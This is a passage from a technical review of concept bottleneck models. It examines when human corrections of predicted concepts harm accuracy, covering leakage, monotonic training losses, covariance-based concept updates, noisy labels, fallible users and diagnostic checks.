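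Ragkousis and Parbhoo report higher task accuracy and more informative explanations, but neither result shows that the model responds better to corrections. Their method could be used to test this, because some leaves of the tree use leaked information and others don't. Researchers could compare how corrections affect the two kinds of leaves within a single model, with the same encoder and size limit.

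## Can correcting only some concepts do harm?

Correcting only some concepts can do harm, even in a model that answers correctly both before any correction and after every concept is set to its true value. Corrections are usually partial, because few people will check all 112 concepts in CUB. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) doubt that correcting so many concepts on a single image would be sensible in practice. If the labelled concepts don't cover everything that matters to the task, as Verghese and colleagues point out, even correcting all of them is a partial correction, because the rest stays as the model encoded it.

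### Mixtures the head has never seen

Most training schemes don't prepare the head for a mix of true and predicted values. Sequential and joint training use only predictions, independent training uses only true values, and the intervention loss adds only fully corrected concept lists. Training on uncorrected and fully corrected lists covers only two of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways to choose which of 50 concepts to correct.

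Correcting only some concepts can do harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has both black wings and a hooked beak. The encoder outputs 0.7 for a feature that is present and 0.3 for one that is absent. The head predicts the species when the two values sum to more than 1.2.

| Black wings | Hooked beak | Right answer | No correction | Wings corrected | Both corrected |
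|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1.4, yes | 1.7, yes | 2.0, yes |
| yes | no | no | 1.0, no | 1.3, **yes** | 1.0, no |
| no | yes | no | 1.0, no | 0.7, no | 1.0, no |
| no | no | no | 0.6, no | 0.3, no | 0.0, no |

If the four kinds of bird are equally common, accuracy is 100% at first, 75% after the user corrects the wings, and 100% again after the user also corrects the beak. Nothing leaks in this example. The harm again comes from a difference in scale, because a corrected 1 adds more to the total than a predicted 0.7.

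The intervention loss can't fix this, because the head already classifies every fully corrected bird correctly. Any threshold between 1.0 and 1.4 works both before correction and after a full correction, but only a threshold between 1.3 and 1.4 also works when the user corrects one concept. A threshold of 1.35 would therefore work in all three cases, but nothing in the training favours it over 1.2.

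Rounding the concepts would remove the difference in scale, but some unfamiliar combinations of values could remain. If the encoder mistakes black wings for brown ones and the user only sets "black wings" to 1, the head receives values that describe a bird whose wings are both black and brown. In a model with a residual channel, a mismatch can remain even after the user corrects every concept, because the residual values don't change.

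### Measuring intervention harm

Verghese and colleagues define harm for any set S of concepts that a user might correct. Write ĉ⁽ˢ⁾ for the list of concept values with true values for the concepts in S and predictions for the rest, and z for the residual values, which stay fixed. The task risk after correcting S is the average task loss L over the data,

R(S) = E[L(y, f(ĉ⁽ˢ⁾, z))],

and the intervention harm is the change from the uncorrected model,

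η(S) = R(S) − R(∅).

The correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero and safe otherwise. In the example above, if each wrong answer has a loss of 1, correcting the wings has a harm of 0.25 and correcting both concepts has a harm of 0.

Harm in this sense differs from a fall in accuracy in two ways that affect the results below. First, the task loss can rise without any decision changing. If a correction lowers the probability of the right species from 90% to 60%, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model still predicts the right species. Second, harm is an average, so a correction can count as safe even if it makes the answer worse for some images, as long as it helps enough on others.

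A set of corrections counts as harmful only if it raises the risk above that of the uncorrected model. Suppose the risk is 0.50 at first, 0.30 after one correction and 0.45 after two. Both corrected states count as safe, although the second correction undid three quarters of the benefit of the first. Verghese and colleagues therefore propose a stricter requirement called monotonicity, which means that correcting one more concept should never raise the risk, whichever concepts the user has already corrected. A model that meets this requirement has no harmful set of corrections.

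### A repaired concept that makes the error larger

Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do harm even when sufficiency and localisation hold. Their proof uses a small construction based on exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.

In terms of birds, suppose a model predicts a score that gives one point for black wings, C, and b points for an eye ring, U:

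Y = C + bU.

Each feature is present in half of the birds, independently of the other. The wings are the only labelled concept, and the encoder gets them wrong for a share p of the birds. A single residual value stores the predicted wing concept XOR the eye ring, Z = Ĉ ⊕ U. To recover the eye ring, the head applies XOR again, since Ĉ ⊕ Z = U. Its prediction is

f(Ĉ, Z) = Ĉ + b(Ĉ ⊕ Z).

With p = 0.1 and b = 3, a black-winged bird without the ring has a true score of 1. If the encoder misses the black wings, then Ĉ = 0 and Z = 0, so the head predicts 0, one point too low. When a user corrects the wing concept to 1, Z remains 0. The head then computes 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, which indicates an eye ring, and predicts 1 + 3 = 4, three points too high. The correction fixes the wing part of the score but makes the larger ring part wrong.

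The same happens to every bird whose wings the encoder got wrong. Before the correction, a tenth of the predictions are off by one point, so the mean squared error is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. Afterwards, the same tenth are off by three points, so the error is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. In general, the correction raises the mean squared error by (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases. The whole increase comes from correcting real mistakes, because overwriting a correct 0 or 1 changes nothing here.

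The share of wrong scores is 10% before and after the correction, so the theorem is about the size of errors, not their frequency. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would show no harm in this construction.

The harm at p = 0.1 also doesn't occur under near-perfect sufficiency. Localisation holds exactly, but the residual supplies only about 0.53 of the 1 bit that the image contains about the score beyond the true wing value. The proof gets closer to sufficiency by making the encoder's mistakes rarer, and keeps the harm large by increasing b. With p = 0.001, the gap shrinks to 0.011 bits, but a harm of 0.8 then requires b to be about 28. That harm equals 0.4% of the variance of the scores, compared with 32% when p = 0.1 and b = 3. As a fraction of the variance, the harm in this construction is always below 4p, so it approaches zero as sufficiency becomes exact. The harm can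 be "arbitrarily large" only in absolute loss, because the proof places no limit on the scale of the scores.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier view of Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote it, that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The proof adds a new kind of failure, different from that of a hybrid model, whose head may ignore corrections. The head in the proof responds to corrections and makes worse predictions as a result, even though it is nearly the best possible head for uncorrected values.

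Training with the intervention loss would discourage this particular code, because if the residual stored the eye ring itself, a full correction would reduce the error from 0.1 to zero. The construction also has only one labelled concept, so its correction is technically full. Verghese and colleagues argue that the same mechanism applies to partial corrections, because the harm arises from changing a concept while the rest of the head's input stays the same. Adding a point for a hooked beak, a second labelled concept that the encoder always predicts correctly, confirms this. Correcting only the wings is then a partial correction and does the same harm.

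### Penalising harmful steps during training

To make partial corrections safer, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss to training. For one example, let ℓ(S) be the task loss after correcting the concepts in S. The monotonic loss is

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))],

where i is one further concept and E averages over examples and over random choices of S and i. If correcting concept i leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it, the penalty is zero. Otherwise the penalty equals the increase. Because it applies to each example separately, a benefit for one bird can't cancel harm to another, which makes it stricter than the definition of harm.

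Five concepts allow 80 such steps, but 50 allow about 28 million billion, so training can only sample them. The method draws five steps for each batch of data. For each step, it picks at random how many concepts the user has already corrected, shuffles the concepts, treats the first that many as corrected, and takes the next one as i. This makes early and late corrections equally likely to appear.

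The model could reduce this penalty by making the encoder's concept predictions worse, since replacing a bad enough prediction with the truth would always help. Verghese and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the predicted concept values as constants in the monotonic loss. The penalty can then change the head and the residual values but not the concept predictions. In the example with wings and beaks, it would leave the outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 unchanged and push the head's threshold from 1.2 towards 1.35.

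The monotonic loss is also zero for a head that ignores the concepts, since corrections then don't change its output. It therefore needs a second loss that rewards good answers on corrected concepts, and Verghese and colleagues use the intervention loss for this.

### How common and how large the harm is

Verghese and colleagues first tried the two losses on generated data. Each case had five labelled concepts and between 2 and 15 unlabelled ones, and a noisy weighted sum of all of them determined a yes-or-no label. The models were linear, with five residual values. They trained 10,500 models, varying the strength of each loss, the number and importance of the unlabelled concepts, and the correlations between concepts. They then tested all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which a user could correct the five concepts.

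Without either loss, 84% of these correction paths were harmful, and full corrections also raised the risk on average. The intervention loss made full corrections beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. On its own, the monotonic loss reduced the harm from full corrections less than the intervention loss did. At moderate strengths, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points. Concept predictions became significantly less accurate when Verghese and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, which supports their reason for including it.

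In these models, as the unlabelled concepts became more important to the label, full corrections did more harm and a larger share of paths became harmful. The worst harm from partial corrections showed no such trend.

In the second study, Verghese and colleagues used the bird photographs of CUB and selected 80 sets of 50 concepts from the original 312 attributes. They estimated that knowing the true values of the concepts in a set would still leave between 60% and 86% of the uncertainty about the species, so every set was far from complete. For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 residual values each: one with neither loss, one with the intervention loss and one with both. They tested all the models on the same 512 random correction orders.

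Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average cross-entropy by 0.0198. With the intervention loss, it lowered the cross-entropy by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the paths in those models still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy before correction was 77.94% with neither loss, 78.21% with the intervention loss and 78.11% with both, so adding the monotonic loss barely reduced accuracy. The intervention loss raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the monotonic loss lowered it to 0.146.

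Verghese and colleagues count a path as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any of its 49 intermediate points, so the size of the rise is more informative than the share of harmful paths. With the intervention loss alone, the worst state found for a concept set raised the loss by 0.0054 on average. If that increase were the same for every image, a 50% probability for the correct species would drop to 49.7%. With both losses, the worst increase was 0.0004, which would lower 50% to 49.98%.

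An average of 0.0054 would also result if one image in a hundred fell from 50% to 29% and the others stayed the same. We therefore can't tell from these averages whether the harm is negligible for every bird or serious for a few.

The benefits were just as small. Supplying the true values of all 50 concepts lowered the loss by only 0.0019 in the models trained with the intervention loss, equivalent to raising a probability from 50% to 50.1%. By contrast, Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid bird model gained substantially from correcting just 22 concepts. His main experiments used the majority-vote labels, while Verghese and colleagues used the noisier labels of individual photographs. Correcting concepts can do little harm when the head depends so little on them, so the study by Verghese and colleagues doesn't show how much harm partial correction could do in a model that responds strongly to its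 concepts.

The random orders may also exaggerate how often users would reach a harmful state. A person who names a wing colour settles all the wing-colour attributes at once, but a random order may correct one of them and leave the others unchanged for another thirty steps. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their states are implausible and that real users may follow a particular order. They suggest drawing training samples from plausible states.

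The experiments did not include random interventions, the method that concept embedding models use to train on partly corrected lists. That method minimises the loss on the partly corrected list, while the monotonic loss penalises an increase in loss from one list to the next. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from this difference and how much from training the head on partial corrections at all.

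### Updating the other concepts after a correction

Other researchers have built models, such as the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues, that revise the predictions for related concepts when a user corrects one. They mainly wanted to save users work, but these updates could also prevent some of the unfamiliar combinations of corrected and predicted concepts that cause harm.

The stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues predicts a joint normal distribution for all the concept logits. The distribution has a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair, which describes how the two logits tend to vary together. If a user changes the logit of concept 1 from its predicted mean μ₁ to η₁, the mean of concept 2 moves to

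μ₂ + (Σ₂₁/Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁),

where Σ₂₁ is the covariance of the two logits and Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues use the example of a yellow warbler whose yellow main colour the model has missed. Suppose the logit for that concept is −1 and the logit for "yellow crown" is 0, a probability of 50%. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, correcting the first logit to 1 raises the second by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, to a probability of 83%. The head then receives the user's value and sampled zeros and ones for the other concepts, never a mixture of a true 1 and a predicted 0.7. This removes the scale problem in the wings and beaks example.

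When correcting one concept also updates related ones, the choice of the corrected logit matters more than in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, because a bad choice also makes the predictions for other concepts worse. The percentile rule of Koh and colleagues sets the logit of a concept that the user confirms to the 95th percentile. If the model's logit was already higher, the rule lowers it, and the update moves related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead limit the new logit to a range that is plausible under the predicted distribution, and allow it to move only towards the user's answer.

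Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data, on CUB, and on CIFAR-10 with automatically generated concepts. It gained more from the first few corrections than an ordinary hard model, an autoregressive model or a concept embedding model. The autoregressive model matched or beat it only when nearly all the concepts were correct, which they attribute to the autoregressive model's independently trained head. The comparison is less informative about concept embedding models, because they were trained without the random interventions that normally prepare them for corrections.

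Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) later added the same kind of update to a finished model. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, they freeze an existing hard model and train only a small module that predicts the covariances. On CUB, the only dataset they used, training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model, and the normalised area under the intervention curve rose from 0.955 to 0.968. A second version, trained on random partial corrections with the same number of concepts corrected each time, reached 0.970 but took almost four hours to train. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which they suggest could help where a regulator has already approved the model.

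In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) train a small network to predict the true value of every concept from the partly corrected list. Their method, concept realignment, keeps the values the user set and replaces the rest with the network's predictions. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Training simulates a sequence of corrections for each image and rewards accurate concept predictions at every step.

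On CUB, a sequentially trained model with realignment took about 16 steps instead of 24 to reach 93.9% accuracy, the same accuracy it has after a full correction. On the animal photographs of AwA2, it reached 98% in 12 steps instead of 19. Realignment can't change the accuracy after a full correction, because by then it has nothing left to update.

On CUB, the head's training made a larger difference than realignment. With the same encoder, the independently trained model had an area under the curve of 2,653 without realignment, while the sequential model had 2,461 without it and 2,511 with it. Realignment, which updates the other concepts, recovered only about a quarter of the gap caused by training the head on predictions.

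Realignment caused no overall loss in the results of Singhi and colleagues, although it could also destroy leaked information. Its network learns to predict true concept values and is not trained to preserve any extra information about the label in the concepts that the user left alone. Even on the celebrity photographs of CelebA, where the concepts are clearly incomplete, the area for jointly trained models rose slightly, from 273.1 to 273.9. However, a network trained on corrections that began with the least certain concepts did worse under random corrections than one trained on random corrections, so a user who departs from the expected order loses part of the benefit.

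### Updating the residual values as well

None of these three methods has a residual channel, so they can't resolve a mismatch between corrected concepts and old residual values. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the stochastic model to cover that case. They place the concept logits and the residual logits in one joint normal distribution, so a correction updates the residual by the same rule that it uses for other concepts. After a full correction, the mean of the residual logits becomes

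μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (z꜀ − μ꜀),

where z꜀ is the list of corrected concept logits, μ꜀ and μᵣ are the original means, Σ꜀꜀ holds the covariances among the concepts and Σᵣ꜀ those between residual and concepts. If Σᵣ꜀ is zero, the residual stays as it was.

In principle, this could repair the exclusive-or construction. When a user corrects the wings there, the residual needs to flip too. The residual always equals the predicted wing value for birds without the ring and the opposite value for birds with it, so a single covariance for the whole dataset would average out to zero and leave the residual unchanged. Marcou and colleagues predict a separate covariance for each image, which could be positive for birds without the ring and negative for birds with it.

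Their model performed well when concepts were missing. With 22 bird concepts and 20 residual values, it identified 68.2% of the species before any correction, compared with 49.0% for the stochastic model without a residual and 64.8% for a concept embedding model. After full correction, its accuracy exceeded the 84.9% that a linear classifier reached from the true concept values alone, rising above 90%, so the residual still added useful information.

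The experiments don't show how much of this came from updating the residual, because Marcou and colleagues also trained the model with the intervention loss and did not test that loss with a fixed residual. In a version with 500 residual values and no intervention loss, corrections hardly changed the accuracy even though the residual could update, so the update alone did not make the head respond to corrections. Marcou and colleagues also warn that the learned covariance between concepts and residual may be weak, in which case a correction barely moves the residual.

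Updates can also make the other concepts worse. On both the complete and incomplete versions of AwA2, the model's average concept AUC fell slightly after the first corrections, then recovered. The stochastic model without a residual showed a similar dip on the complete version. One possible cause is that Marcou and colleagues returned to the percentile rule, which can shift related concepts in the wrong direction when the model is already confident.

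Their accuracy curves average over random choices of concepts, so a curve could rise even if correcting some sets of concepts does harm. Detecting this would require measuring the harm of each set separately, as Verghese and colleagues do, with a definition of harm that lets the residual change.

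## When is leakage the cause, and when is it something else?

A correction can fail because of leakage, but also because the inserted label is wrong, the concepts or the head can't support the right answer, the inserted value never appeared in the head's training, or the person makes a mistake. Some of these other problems also encourage leakage, which makes them harder to distinguish from it. When a correction makes a decision worse, researchers often suspect leakage, and Parisini and colleagues call poor intervention performance a perfectly specific sign of it.

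### Labels that are wrong for the photograph

Correcting a concept can lower accuracy even without leakage if the annotations used as "true values" are wrong. Suppose a dataset contains two equally common bird species, one with black wings and one without. Crowdworkers mark the wings correctly in 80% of photographs. An encoder trained on these marks learns to output 0.8 for the first species and 0.2 for the second, and the head identifies every bird correctly. If an evaluator then replaces each output with the mark for that photograph, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. A model with hard concepts would round 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct values, 1 and 0, and would lose the same 20 points when they were replaced, because the marks are wrong for one bird in five.

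Under the formal definitions, this is leakage, because the mark provides only 0.28 bits of information about the species while the encoder's output provides the full 1 bit. Yet the output contains only the real wing colour, so a positive leakage score can mean that the encoder has averaged out the annotators' mistakes.

Most studies on CUB reduce this noise with a majority vote within each species. One informal, unreviewed experiment left out the vote and used the labels of individual photographs, with these approximate results:

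| Training scheme | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | near 0% | 50% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Joint | 70% | 15% |

The independent head learned from annotated values, so its 50% accuracy roughly indicates how well these labels support the task. With majority-voted labels, the equivalent figure is 100%. Annotator mistakes, hidden body parts and real differences between birds of the same species probably all contribute to the gap.

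Of the 55 points the joint model lost, about 20 (from 70% to 50%) are accuracy that the independent head could not get from the labels. The joint model's predictions probably contained information that the labels lack, either through leakage in the usual sense or because the encoder had averaged out mistakes. The joint model lost the other 35 points because its head used the labels less well than a head trained on them.

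The sequential model's 10-point drop is harder to attribute. Poor labels can't be the whole explanation, since the independent head did better with them. But label noise may have contributed indirectly, because an encoder trained on inconsistent labels tends to output moderate probabilities. Replacing these with zeros and ones changes the head's input more than it would with clean labels, which could cause the head to make errors even without leakage.

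After full correction, the joint model was still 15 points less accurate than the sequential one. Label quality can't explain this difference, because both models received the same kind of labels. Leakage is a likely cause, although a private code between encoder and head would have a similar effect. The figures are rough, however. The same write-up gives the independent model's corrected accuracy as about 40%, and it is unclear whether the corrections used raw labels or averages of them.

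Noisy labels don't always make corrections harmful. In *Measuring What Matters*, a model trained on the raw labels of 25 bird species improved from 39.6% to 70.6% after a full correction. Its head had learned from annotated concept values, as in independent training. This result comes from a single training run on an eighth of the species, but it shows that correcting with imperfect labels can help when the head was trained on labels of the same kind.

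### Two pitfalls in the standard bird benchmark

Shin and colleagues selected bird photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly. Correcting these concepts should have changed nothing, but the error kept rising, to more than seven times its original value. The cause was the common practice of entering 0 for any attribute that isn't visible. If a black tern's wings are out of view, this rule sets "black wings" to 0, even though black terns have black wings. Koh and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving such values unchanged.

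The majority vote creates another problem. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a few show white ones. The vote labels every black tern as having black underparts, and the head learns this rule. If a user truthfully enters "white" for one of the exceptions, a correct decision can become wrong. Shin and colleagues found that corrections reduced the error for these birds only when they changed the value to black.

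Shin and colleagues warn that the same practice could be unfair to people. In their example, which they concede may be somewhat exaggerated, a model predicts occupations from photographs and uses race as a concept. If most physicians in the data are white, the model might recognise an Asian physician only when the race concept has the wrong value.

The vote also makes benchmark results too optimistic. The "true values" in the benchmark depend on the species, which is what the user is trying to find out. A person who sees only the photograph can't supply them reliably, so the perfect accuracy reached by correcting every concept on CUB is not a realistic target.

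### Missing concepts and heads that are too simple

*Measuring What Matters* avoids uncertain labels by studying failures on computer-drawn robots of two fictional types. A known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts, so the researchers know every concept value exactly. The standard model's head is a logistic regression trained on the true concept values.

With seven well-chosen concepts, corrections raised this model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the 88% of an ordinary network. Another version replaced the general foot shape, pointy or flat, with the six specific foot types seen in training. Corrections to that version raised accuracy from 77.6% to only 85.7%. Four in ten robots had a foot type that wasn't on the list, so the correct value for all their foot concepts was 0, and the head had no information about whether their feet were pointy. With every concept corrected,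 the model correctly classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

Leakage doesn't explain this shortfall. When the researchers rounded the model's concept predictions, accuracy did not change, so the head was not relying on anything beyond the concept values. Shin and colleagues found a similar limit with generated data. When they hid half of the concepts, correcting all the others still left an error of about 13%, compared with zero when they hid none.

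A head that is too simple can produce the same pattern. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear head can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so with a perfect encoder and hard concepts it scores at most 75% both before and after a correction. In joint training with soft concepts, the encoder may learn to compensate for the simple head by leaking information about the answer through its concept values. The model could then reach 100%, but a full correction would bring it back to 75% or lower.

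Parisini and colleagues measured both limits on three artificial tasks by training heads on true concept values. Each head performed the original task perfectly.

| Task | Linear head, after adding non-linear terms to the task | Head trained with some concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three signs | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| Flat shapes | 80.7% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 85.9% | 65.5% |

They point out that the two problems are hard to distinguish, since both reduce task accuracy and raise leakage scores.

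Developers can also restrict a head deliberately. In the robot task, having knees counts slightly against one of the two types, but a developer might assume that it can't and forbid a negative weight. Setting the weight to zero, as this constraint does, lowered the head's training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%. It also made the whole model more accurate before corrections, because the encoder could only guess about knees. But correcting every concept then added just 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint, because the head now ignored the concept that most often needed correcting.

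### The value that replaces the prediction

A correction can change the answer to a concept question, but it also changes the number or vector that represents that answer. If a concept's logits range from −3 to 3 in training and an evaluator enters 10, the concept's contribution to a linear head's output is more than three times its largest in training. The percentile rule of Koh and colleagues avoids such extremes, but setting many concepts to high or low percentiles at once can still produce an input unlike those in training.

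*Measuring What Matters* separates these two effects by correcting models with their own rounded answers. If the prediction for a concept is 0.8, the researchers replace it with the value for "present", as they would if a user had confirmed the concept. No answer changes, so any change in accuracy must come from replacing the predicted value.

The table compares this test with ordinary corrections of the same robots. The label-free models have no human concept labels and take their concept scores from CLIP, a pretrained network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

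| Model and concepts | Change with its own answers | Change with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, seven chosen concepts | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Label-free model, list with specific foot types | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| Label-free model, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Label-free model, single words chosen with CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

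The label-free models lost about as much accuracy with their own answers as with true values, so wrong answers can't explain most of the harm. *Measuring What Matters* attributes the loss to leakage, which is plausible because these heads learned from continuous scores that may contain much more than the concepts. But a correction in these models inserts the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores, so it also changes the scale of the head's input. The test doesn't separate the effect of that change from leakage.

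A positive intervention gain can hide a loss. In the embedding model, replacing the mixed vectors took away 16.4 points, but correcting the answers added 34.4, for a net gain of 18.0.

Correcting concepts also made label-free models less accurate on real photographs. On the 25 bird species, a full correction reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts annotated by clinicians, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections and returned to 68.8% after all of them. A model trained on the clinicians' concepts improved from 69.0% to 83.8%.

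Some designs lose accuracy because of how they apply a correction. To correct a concept, the probabilistic concept bottleneck model replaces a vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If the encoder can't recognise the concept, these two learned vectors are almost identical, so the correction removes information about the image and adds almost none about the concept.

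The energy-based concept bottleneck model predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards. With the seven chosen robot concepts, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% after at most one correction per robot, then rose to 91.0% after full corrections. On the list with specific foot types, both of Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores were almost zero for this model, but entering its own answers as corrections still lowered its accuracy by 6 points. This loss came from the switch to predicting from the concepts, not from leakage.

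### People who enter the wrong value

In benchmarks, researchers usually assume that the person correcting the model is always right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model can hand a concept, or the final decision, to a person when it predicts that the person will be more reliable. The developer sets a penalty for each request so that the model doesn't ask too often.

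An experiment on CUB simulated fallible concept answers from the uncertainty that annotators had recorded, but assumed that people always knew the species. When the penalty for consulting people was low, the model passed almost every final decision to them. When the penalty was higher, the model was no more accurate than a version that couldn't ask about concepts. The main experiments used independent training, so the heads had not learned to rely on leaked information, but the concept answers weren't good enough to help.

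How much corrections help depends on which concepts the corrector gets right, not just on overall accuracy. In the robot task, a simulated expert and a large language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, while the language model was right about knees only half the time. With at most one correction per robot, the expert raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, but the language model lowered it to 83.9%. When the researchers swapped only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, accuracy with the expert fell to 84.0% and accuracy with the language model rose to 88.5%.

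In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs as one of two sparrow species. Some participants could change the model's six concept values. The models for both tasks had independently trained heads.

| Task | Wrong concepts that users changed | Right concepts that users changed | Users' accuracy when they changed something | Users' accuracy when they changed nothing |
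|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% | 88% | 79% |

Users targeted the errors, but they left most of them in place and also changed some correct values. Since most concept predictions are usually right, these new errors can easily outnumber the corrections. At the rates for emails, users would introduce more errors than they fixed unless the encoder got at least 29% of the concepts wrong. For sparrows, the threshold would be 13%.

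Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when they are objective and easy to identify. A sparrow's striped chest is easier to verify than the "operational tone" of an email. But the higher accuracy for sparrows doesn't prove that the changes caused it, because more motivated users may have been more likely to interact with the model.

### Checks that separate the causes

Five checks can narrow down the cause when a correction fails.

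1. **Retrain the same type of head on true concept values.** Low accuracy on new cases means that true values can't support the task with this head. If a more flexible head does better, the original was too simple. If no head does, the concept set is probably incomplete or the labels are unreliable. Parisini and colleagues trained such reference heads on artificial and real datasets.

2. **Compare the original model with the retrained head after a full correction.** This gives the intervention score. If the original model is less accurate, its head handles true values badly. If the two are equally accurate but the original model was better before the correction, its predictions contained useful information that the true values lack. Parisini and colleagues measured this score on all their datasets.

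3. **Repeat the comparison on reliably labelled cases.** If the harm disappears, the labels were probably responsible. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the annotations by hand, though they did this to avoid confusing users, not to test for leakage. The robot benchmark has exact labels for every case.

4. **Vary the inserted value without changing the answer.** An evaluator could enter 1, a percentile or the encoder's average output for images that have the concept. If the harm changes, it depends partly on how the head interprets the number. The test with a model's own answers is related, but it changes the answer and keeps the rule for inserting it.

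5. **Vary the leakage alone.** A researcher could replace each soft value with the encoder's average output for images with the same rounded answer, then train a new head on these averages. This keeps the typical scale of the values but removes the small differences that carry extra information. If the original head loses more from the same corrections than the new one, the extra information is the likely cause. None of the studies discussed here has isolated leakage in this way.

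The invented bird task shows why varying the inserted value isn't enough. The encoder's average output for black-winged birds is 0.71. Entering 0.71 would give 90% accuracy, compared with 60% for entering 1, because the head outputs "yes" only above 0.8. Most of the harm would disappear, even though leakage caused the head to respond wrongly to a 1. A head trained on the averages would score 90% before and after the correction, while the original head would still fall from 100% to 90%.

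Exchanging heads between models can miss leakage, so it can't replace these checks. In the informal experiment on raw bird labels, jointly trained models that started from the same pretrained network encoded extra information in such similar ways that their heads worked well with each other's encoders.

### Is poor intervention performance proof of leakage?

Wrong labels or a mistaken user can make accuracy fall after a correction even in a model with hard concepts, so a fall alone does not prove leakage. The intervention score is stronger evidence because it largely accounts for noisy labels, missing concepts and a head that is too simple.

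Even so, the intervention score can be positive without leakage. In the earlier example with three concepts, the encoder's outputs contain no extra information, but the linear head gives the first concept more weight to make up for its narrower range. After a full correction, the head misclassifies two of the eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally common, the intervention score is 25 points despite zero leakage, which contradicts the claim of perfect specificity.

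Measuring leakage directly doesn't establish the cause either. A model may leak without its head using the extra information, and noisy labels can raise the leakage score. To attribute a failed correction to leakage, researchers need to show that the concept predictions contain extra information and that removing it, with everything else unchanged, removes the harm.
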